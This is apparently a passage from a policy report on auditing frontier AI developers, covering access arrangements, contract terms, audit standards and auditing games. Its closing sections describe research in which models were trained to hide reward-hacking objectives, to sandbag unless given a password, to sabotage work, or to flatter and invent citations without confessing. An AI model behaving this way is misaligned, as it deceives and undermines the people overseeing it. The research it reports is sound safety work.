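Auditors and developers can choose how to arrange secure access. A monitored laptop belongs to the developer, which records what the auditor does on it and blocks copying. A clean room is a supervised room on the developer's premises where auditors can examine material but take out only notes the developer has checked. The costs below are rough estimates, except for the computing cost of an enclave.

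| Arrangement | What it permits | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Prompts and, if the developer agrees, next-word probabilities, unprotected versions and retraining | Low; mostly computing | The developer can see the tests and controls which model answers |
| Monitored laptop | Reading logs, transcripts and documents away from the office | A few thousand dollars per auditor, plus monitoring | Anyone can photograph a screen |
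| On-site clean room | Work with weights, source code and the most sensitive records | A supervised room, travel and slower work | Auditors lack their usual tools and colleagues |
| Secure enclave | Agreed tests, with the weights and the questions each hidden from the other side | Under 5 per cent more computing, plus a lot of engineering for large models | Covers only the tests that both sides approved |
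| Embedded evaluators | Following training and decisions as they happen, and questioning staff | About $3 million a year for six people at $500,000 each | Evaluators may start to see things as the company does |

Most audits need a combination of types of access. Someone checking which version the developer tested can read the training logs on a laptop and doesn't need the weights. A red-teamer needs the model without its safeguards but may be able to work remotely. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

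Another proposal is to have an AI system summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to show anyone. If the developer's model writes the summary, the audit depends on the system it is meant to examine. The auditor should at least choose the summarising model and compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

### Testing a model that neither side can see

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data and code hidden from the machine's operator. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried using one for an evaluation with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small rehearsal that used no confidential material. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, replaced Anthropic's confidential model, and five rows from a public set of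 biology questions replaced the institute's confidential test.

Each side first supplied a mock version of its material, in the right format but with invented content, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code. The enclave, which ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, gave them a signed statement of what software it was running. It received the model and the questions in encrypted form, ran the test, and sent the results only to the researcher who had started it. It then shut down and erased the remaining data.

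With everyone on a call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent almost 27 minutes agreeing on what to run. At that rate, an auditor who wanted to try 50 variations of a test would need over 22 hours of meetings. Approving a set of related tests at once would reduce the meeting time, but the developer would have to trust the auditor more.

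Scale is the main technical obstacle to using this system on frontier models. GPT-2 fits easily on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. The researcher in the pilot could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide. Some participants asked for a simple sign that a result was genuine, like the padlock in a web browser. Tests of AI agents would also require the agent's tools and sandbox to run inside the protected system or connect to it safely.

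In the later pilot with Google, the model's weights and the testers' unreleased prompts were real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the answers. That is real progress in two years, although Flash-Lite was the lightest model in its family and the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud. NIST is now working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

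Even with a perfect enclave, an auditor can't confirm that the model inside is the one customers use without also comparing it with the live service. The auditor also can't use the enclave to answer questions about the company, such as why a manager overruled the testing team.

### Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the broadest offer of access to a company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. This was the first of three proposed steps towards slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. The other two were common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and co-ordination with authoritarian governments.

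The embedded team would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Without such a team, outsiders would have little way of knowing whether a company that promised to slow down had done so. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding such a team immediately and called on governments to require other developers to do the same.

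Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. According to Krywko, Amodei said the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. That limit is important, but "proprietary" could describe most of what happens inside a company.

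On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Six METR employees followed in October and received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

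METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic's report had not concluded. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), apparently drawing on METR's work, reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. METR seems free to reach unwelcome conclusions, since it published such findings three weeks after moving in.

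METR was much less free to explain its conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about AI-accelerated research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

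Anthropic's reason is serious, particularly for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR itself was very unsure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. The redactions illustrate the problem, since another evaluator can't repeat an assessment without seeing the evidence behind it. A partial remedy would be to let a second organisation, bound by the same confidentiality terms, read everything and publish whether it agrees with METR.

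Amodei originally argued for outside evaluators because, although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picks out that sentence as an important concession. In METR's assessment, Anthropic still chose what evidence to include and omit, though it no longer controlled the conclusions.

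By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was proposing embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. Until a law requires them, a developer can withdraw access as easily as it granted it. Three days before the first part of the essay appeared, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute. The institute was presumably UK AISI, which has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

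### Friday drinks and resident inspectors

Chiodo objects that evaluators who have a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the redaction clause. Chiodo thinks a proposal that starts by reserving the right to withhold information has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects redactions to be made for political and commercial reasons.

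Chiodo's two main points are in tension. Auditors need access to staff, but regular contact with staff makes auditors sympathetic to them. Evaluators who visit for a week see less but stay more detached. METR's November disagreement with Anthropic is mildly reassuring, but capture would take longer than three weeks to show.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes station supervisors inside large banks. That practice has a mixed record. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, while its main federal regulator had about 65 examiners based at the bank. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, studied the culture of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

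Nuclear power is a closer parallel in some ways, since an accident can harm people far from the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and has traditionally moved them after seven years at most to keep them from becoming too close to the plant's staff. Resident inspectors can also miss serious problems, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

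Unlike METR's team, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also work for a public authority, and the company can't ask them to leave. Embedded AI evaluators need the developer's permission to stay, so they have more reason to avoid offending it. It would be sensible to rotate them sooner than nuclear inspectors and to have a colleague who has never met the developer's staff review every conclusion. Apollo Research's placement at OpenAI is limited to four months, though that is barely enough time to learn how a large company works.

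### The contract terms that matter

Three of METR's projects in 2026 show how much terms can vary, even for the same evaluator.

| Project | Developer's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February–March pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Could redact claims or withdraw silently, but not approve the final text | Except where the report said so, no redacted information was important to the conclusions |
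| October review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes of wording and method |
| November assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose this | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The October review was published under the strictest terms but had no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they had read only the company's internal report, under terms that predated the employee-like access. In November, METR had seen far more, so there was far more to redact. Few redactions may just mean that the evaluator saw little.

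According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the pilot project, METR would have treated a company that withdrew as if it had never taken part. This term probably makes it easier to recruit companies for a voluntary pilot. In a regular audit, however, it would let a developer with bad results withdraw without any record of its participation, so the auditor should announce who is taking part before the work starts.

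A short visit can be enough to answer a narrow question. One METR staff member found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in three weeks, much as two testers did at OpenAI. But access has to come early enough to affect a decision, and the developer has to complete its review promptly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the period up to 16 March. The companies spent April reviewing what METR could disclose, and the findings were two months old when the report was published in mid-May. A contract should set deadlines for answering requests for records, correcting factual errors and proposing redactions.

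The right to publish should cover the conclusions, the limits on access and the existence of every important redaction. Evaluators could judge redactions as METR (2026) did in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted report, then considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material. Evaluators need the right to see the original to make these judgements.

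Someone also has to settle disagreements between the auditor and the developer over redactions. Under the November terms, Anthropic had the final say. A better contract would name a neutral expert, bound by confidentiality, who must rule within perhaps ten working days. The auditor should also keep a dated log of every request and refusal, publish a summary, and be free to resign and say why. If minimum terms applied to every developer, auditors would not have to negotiate each of these protections separately. The AEF-1 standard is an attempt to set some minimum terms.

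The last term is legal protection, usually called a safe harbour. Trying to break a model's safeguards often violates the developer's terms of service and may expose the tester to claims under anti-hacking laws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. This promise matters most to outsiders without a contract, but hired auditors also need it in writing, especially if their findings embarrass the developer.

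However, a developer can waive only its own claims. It can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges or third parties from suing over damage to their systems. A test caused such damage when UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Brundage and colleagues therefore want policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices. An auditor who ran a dangerous cyber test in a badly secured sandbox would still be liable for any resulting harm.

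## Setting the standards an audit follows

A safe harbour for auditors who follow established best practices works only if such practices exist. The Illinois act's requirement that auditors follow generally accepted standards likewise assumes that such standards exist. Several documents could qualify, but they serve different purposes, and none covers everything a frontier AI audit needs.

Criteria are what the auditor judges the developer against. Procedures govern how the auditor works, and reporting rules govern what the report must contain. In financial auditing, the corresponding rules set how a company values its inventory, require the auditor to attend the stock count, and set the form of the opinion. Good procedures can't make up for a bad criterion. Even a careful audit is useless if it only checks whether a developer kept a promise that required nothing of it.

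### What the developer has to meet

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it can justify the omission. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue the certificates. The assurance firm Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing risk and follows it, but it is weak evidence about any particular model because the company decides how much risk to accept.

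The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and offers no certification. It groups 72 desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation has set and documented its risk tolerance, but the framework doesn't suggest what that tolerance should be. An auditor can use the list to spot topics a developer has ignored, but not to pass or fail the developer.

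AIUC-1 is narrower and easier to test. It covers AI agents that businesses buy, and its requirements fall under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The 2026 offering that Desai describes pairs it with a SOC 2 examination, whose published criteria cover security and, if the client chooses, areas such as confidentiality and privacy. The pairing suits a company buying a customer-service agent, because the company needs to know that the vendor protects its data and that the agent resists manipulation. But the pairing wasn't designed to judge whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon.

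### How the auditor works and reports

ISAE 3000 is the accounting profession's general standard for assurance work on subjects other than financial statements. Large accounting firms have used it for the EU's mandatory audits of online platforms. It covers planning, evidence, professional scepticism and the form of the conclusion, but not how to test a model.

The most useful rule in ISAE 3000 for frontier AI is that the auditor must check, before starting work, that the criteria are suitable and that readers will have access to them. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are incomplete if they leave out something that could reasonably affect readers' decisions. An auditor therefore has grounds to refuse an engagement if the developer's safety framework is too vague to judge anything by.

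Technical procedures are less settled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published its guide to automated tests, but NIST decided in 2025 not to prescribe particular methods in its proposed draft for an international testing standard, because the methods were changing too fast. A later NIST draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage process for designing their own evaluations. Comments are due by 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

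In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three ways developers use outsiders. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or checking the reasoning that leads from results to a release decision. They can test robustness by applying their own methods or attacking the safeguards. They can also supply expertise that the developer's staff lack. This third use is helpful but isn't an audit, because the outsiders are helping to produce the work that an auditor would check.

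The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. This saves effort, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far from the threshold a model appears to be. An auditor should therefore apply at least one independent method before accepting that confirmation is enough. The Forum says its report describes current practice, and that no prescribed standards existed when the report was published.

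AEF-1 is a standard, with a checklist, covering an evaluator's independence, access and disclosures. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the network, so evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that the field should codify and enforce, but says that far more work is needed.

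The letter also asks developers to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. This rule would be valuable because a single agreed conclusion can hide serious disagreement. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. It makes an exception for dangerous details, such as weapons-related test questions and working attacks on safeguards.

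| Document | Criteria for the developer | Procedures for the auditor | Reporting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A working management system | None | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Desirable outcomes, with no pass mark | None | None |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Requirements for agents and for company controls | Technical tests and an accountant's examination | A certificate and an accountant's report |
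| ISAE 3000 | None, but the auditor must check that they are suitable | Planning, evidence and scepticism | Form of the conclusion |
| Frontier Model Forum report | None | A choice of methods, none compulsory | General advice |
| AEF-1 | None | Conditions of independence and access | A checklist of disclosures |

None of these documents sets a limit on a frontier model's dangerous abilities or on how often its safeguards may fail. The EU's Code of Practice also leaves developers to define which risks they will accept. For now, the most specific criteria an auditor can use are usually in the developer's own safety framework.

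### Passing by promising little

Suppose one developer promises to run a human uplift study before every release and to delay any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. A second promises to "consider biological risks as appropriate". If the first developer skips one study because of a deadline, its audit report will record a deviation. The second can do far less testing and get a clean report. If customers compare only the reports, they will prefer the less careful company.

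The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation, so cautious lawyers might also advise developers to make fewer specific promises.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reduces the problem. A developer's safety framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. Omitting any of the ten is a breach, even if the developer does everything the framework promises. The developer must also follow its framework. It can lower its standards, but if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

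The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company with a weak framework therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises strong protection. The auditor also checks compliance with this ban.

However, the act doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A developer could set its danger threshold at a model that can plan and carry out an entire biological attack unaided, then truthfully report that no model has come close. An auditor could criticise that choice when assessing the developer's internal controls, but might still have to find the developer in substantial compliance. Much may depend on what "generally accepted auditing standards" turns out to mean. If those standards include the accountants' rule on suitable criteria, auditors will have to ask whether a framework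 is good enough to audit against.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against applicable regulations and the industry's best practices as well as their own policies. An audit report could give separate conclusions on whether the developer kept its promises and whether those promises were adequate. The second would be more contentious because the auditor would have to choose and defend a benchmark. An auditor could start by comparing the developer's framework with those of the other large developers and listing every important protection that most of them promise but this developer doesn't. This would at least prevent a developer from appearing safest because its framework is vague.

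### From a claim to a conclusion

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. Apollo designed this approach to address the risk that models covertly subvert their developers, but it also works for a claim such as "our safeguards block assistance with biological weapons".

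Nobody can test that claim as written, because it doesn't specify the model, the type of user, what counts as assistance, or whether one failure in a million would make it false. The auditor might turn it into the criterion that the safeguards on the public version stop people without specialist training from getting expert-level help to make or release a biological weapon. Help would count only if it isn't already public in a similar form, an exclusion taken from the Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk.

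The auditor then chooses tests and sets the threshold before seeing any results. In this example, the safeguards must pass two tests:

- On single requests, the auditor must be able to say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.
- Expert red-teamers must fail to find a general way around the safeguards in 300 hours.

No standard specifies the 1 per cent or the 300 hours, so the report has to justify both figures. The justification should cover how many people use the model and how much harm one success could do.

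Biosecurity experts write 900 new requests. The auditor sends them to a version of the model without safeguards and keeps the 600 that get harmful answers, because the model may lack the information to answer the other 300. A second expert checks that the 600 measure help with weapons rather than general knowledge of microbiology, as the Frontier Model Forum tells reviewers to do. The auditor then sends the 600 requests to the protected model through an ordinary customer account and compares deployment records to confirm that other customers had the same version.

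Suppose one request gets a harmful answer. If the requests are independent, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.8 per cent, so the safeguards pass. With two harmful answers the figure would be just over 1 per cent, and they would fail. Suppose also that the red-teamers find no general bypass. The auditor could then write:

> We tested version 4.1 of the model, as served to the public, from 6 to 31 March 2028. In our opinion, its safeguards met the stated criterion for text requests in English. The model gave harmful help on one of 600 requests, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.8 per cent on similar requests. In 300 hours, expert attackers found no general way around the safeguards. We did not examine images, other languages, versions retrained by customers, the company's internal models, or what a thief could do with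 the weights. This conclusion lapses if the company changes the model, its filters or its standing instructions, or if someone discovers an attack that defeats the safeguards.

This is much narrower than the developer's claim, and the developer will be tempted to quote only the second sentence. The contract should require anyone who quotes the conclusion to include the exclusions.

If the red-teamers had found a general bypass, the safeguards would have failed, no matter how well they handled single requests. The developer could fix the flaw and ask for a new test, but the report should still record the original failure. Otherwise, readers would not learn that experts had broken the safeguards within 300 hours.

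### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires audits but defines important terms loosely. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex and racial or ethnic group by the rate for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law doesn't set a failing score.

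The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules narrowed this to tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions. An employer could therefore decide that it needed no audit because its recruiters gave enough weight to other factors.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a check of 391 employers by 155 student investigators, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, each under 5 per cent of employers. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because a missing report might mean that an employer had ignored the law, used no such tool or decided that its tool wasn't covered. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which might mean that the tools were fair or that employers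 with worse results found a reason not to publish.

Enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as an example of an audit requirement that was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

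The worst of these problems probably won't recur in Illinois. The state's act uses numerical thresholds for computing and revenue, and it covers so few companies that the attorney general could list them all and notice a missing report. New York's law applied to thousands of employers, and outsiders often couldn't tell which tools an employer used.

The problem of discretion does carry over to Illinois. A developer there can't easily decide that it is exempt, but it can choose its own danger thresholds and has some freedom to decide when it has "substantially modified" a model. The auditor must decide which deviations are "material". As in New York, the public may see uniformly good reports and be unable to tell whether the companies are safe or their definitions are generous. Illinois could reduce this risk by publishing guidance with examples of material deviations before the first audits.

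### Fixed rules or general principles

New York set a loose rule for who needed an audit and a rigid rule for what to calculate. Loose and rigid rules have different weaknesses.

Fixed rules are easy to apply and make reports comparable, but companies can optimise for them. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. A public rule that a model must refuse 99 per cent of a fixed set of requests would encourage developers to train on those requests. A model that recognised the test might also behave better during it than in normal use, even if nobody intended this.

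Checklists can also distract auditors from the principle behind them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer given to the checklist question, "No", was correct. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

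AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts clearly is broad enough to cover a job offer, so Bak-Coleman's criticism applies more to the checklist than to the whole standard. But a busy evaluator will probably answer only the questions on the form. Adding a question about the previous four years and any current job discussions would easily close this gap.

General principles adapt better to new models, but they let developers shop for a lenient auditor. If the only rule is that testing must be "adequate", a developer can ask three firms how much testing they would require and hire the least demanding. The two stricter firms lose the work and learn to require less next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement to prevent this. Regulators could also copy a rule for American listed companies, which must announce a change of auditor and disclose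 certain disagreements with the previous one.

A sensible standard would specify what auditors must disclose and let them choose most of the tests. It could require every report to state which version of the model the auditor tested, how much effort went into eliciting its capabilities, what the developer refused to provide, and which other firms the developer had approached for the audit. Auditors would choose their own test questions and keep them secret, which makes the tests harder to game. A few minimum testing requirements would still help. For example, the standard could bar auditors from concluding that safeguards work unless experts have tried to break them. Standard-setters should review these minimums at least once a year, because a demanding test may become trivial within that time.

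### When conclusions expire

A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, so the figures don't change after the auditor signs. A frontier developer, however, may change its system the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

Different parts of a report would expire at different times.

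| What changes | Conclusions that may lapse | What could renew them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Abilities and safeguards | New tests of both |
| It changes a filter or the standing instructions | Safeguards | A rerun of the safeguard tests |
| It gives the model new tools | What the model can do as an agent | Tests with those tools |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Safeguards | An attempt to use the attack |
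| Researchers find a better elicitation method | Findings that the model lacks an ability | A retest with the new method |
| The head of safety leaves or loses authority | Internal controls | Interviews and a check of recent decisions |

New attacks and elicitation methods can make an audit's conclusion obsolete even if the developer has changed nothing. Someone on the audit team therefore has to follow outside research, even when the developer has promised to report its own changes.

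Automatic expiry could make reports nearly useless if it applied to every change. If a developer adjusted its filters every two weeks, a conclusion would rarely last longer than that. The auditor and developer need to agree in advance which changes are too small to matter, and a quick automated test can help to check the rest. In the biological weapons example, software could send a fresh sample of requests to the model after every update, and experts would read only the answers that the software flagged. If the failure rate rose above the agreed limit, the auditor would suspend the conclusion and investigate.

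Brundage and colleagues suggest combining automated monitoring of this kind with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and with periodic deep assessments of things that change more slowly, such as governance. AIUC-1's quarterly retesting is a simpler approach. It limits how long a problem can go unnoticed, but a model could still change several times between tests.

The Illinois act doesn't directly address when an audit expires. A substantially modified model needs a new transparency report but not a new audit, and nobody has to mark an old audit report as out of date. A developer could therefore replace the audited model a month after publication and leave a favourable report on its website for most of a year. Auditors can prevent this by contract. The developer should have to tell the auditor about any change on an agreed list before making it, and the auditor should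 keep a public page showing which conclusions are still in force, which have lapsed and why.

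## Testing whether auditors find known problems

When an auditor reports no serious problems, the system may be safe or the auditor may have missed something. Readers can't tell which, and usually nobody finds out unless something later goes wrong. Blind tests avoid this problem by using models with flaws that the testers already know about. In what researchers call an auditing game, a red team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. A referee then compares the blue team's answer with the actual flaw.

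### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when those scores are wrong. They trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to hide its objective when questioned. The model developed habits that looked unrelated, such as recommending bottled water too often.

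Three of the four teams worked out the objective. All three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used interpretability tools, trick prompts and searches of the data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts. This supports the case for deeper access, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The training data also included documents that described the flaw, which a real developer's data would rarely contain.

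Every team audited a model that had a flaw, so the game couldn't measure how often teams would report a flaw in a model that had none.

### Harmless models and false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, led by UK AISI. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

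The blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but its total of two correct was still slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

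More encouragingly, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be mainly needs its highest score, and often doesn't need to know why it scored lower before. Auditors need permission to retrain the model to use this method, so they have a good reason to ask for it.

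Anthropic's own pre-release audit did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated roughly 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the models. The researcher got all five right, which would happen by luck once in 32 tries.

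On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always caught the sabotage, but its overall report left those examples out, and milder oddities in other transcripts outweighed them in the average scores. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Any audit firm that uses automated testing should do the same, because it takes a few hours and the averages can look normal even when the worst transcripts contain strong evidence of misbehavior.

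### Which tools and access helped

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, which makes it hard to learn from them which tools work, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent writes tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it.

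*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger collection of 56 flawed models. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They used two methods to instil the behaviours and two more to train the models not to confess, making one model for each combination. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

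| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | Raw text interface | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with a helper | Raw text interface | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper | Raw text interface | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Raw text interface | 34.5–35.0% |
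| Summaries from an automated red-teaming program | Chat | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | Model internals | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need the model's weights, but they needed an interface that accepts raw text, which developers don't always offer. This is a small request for an auditor to make. The helper mattered as much as the access. Without one, the agent left the raw-text tool unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

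Interpretability tools helped less in *AuditBench* than in the earlier game, where Anthropic had found both the tools and searches of the training data important for winning. One likely explanation is that *AuditBench* agents had no training data to search. Another is how the red team made each flaw. When models had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had received the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

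The training method also affected how well every other tool worked. Average success was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. All these rates overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, while an audit report can't offer ten incompatible conclusions.

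### Planted flaws and natural ones

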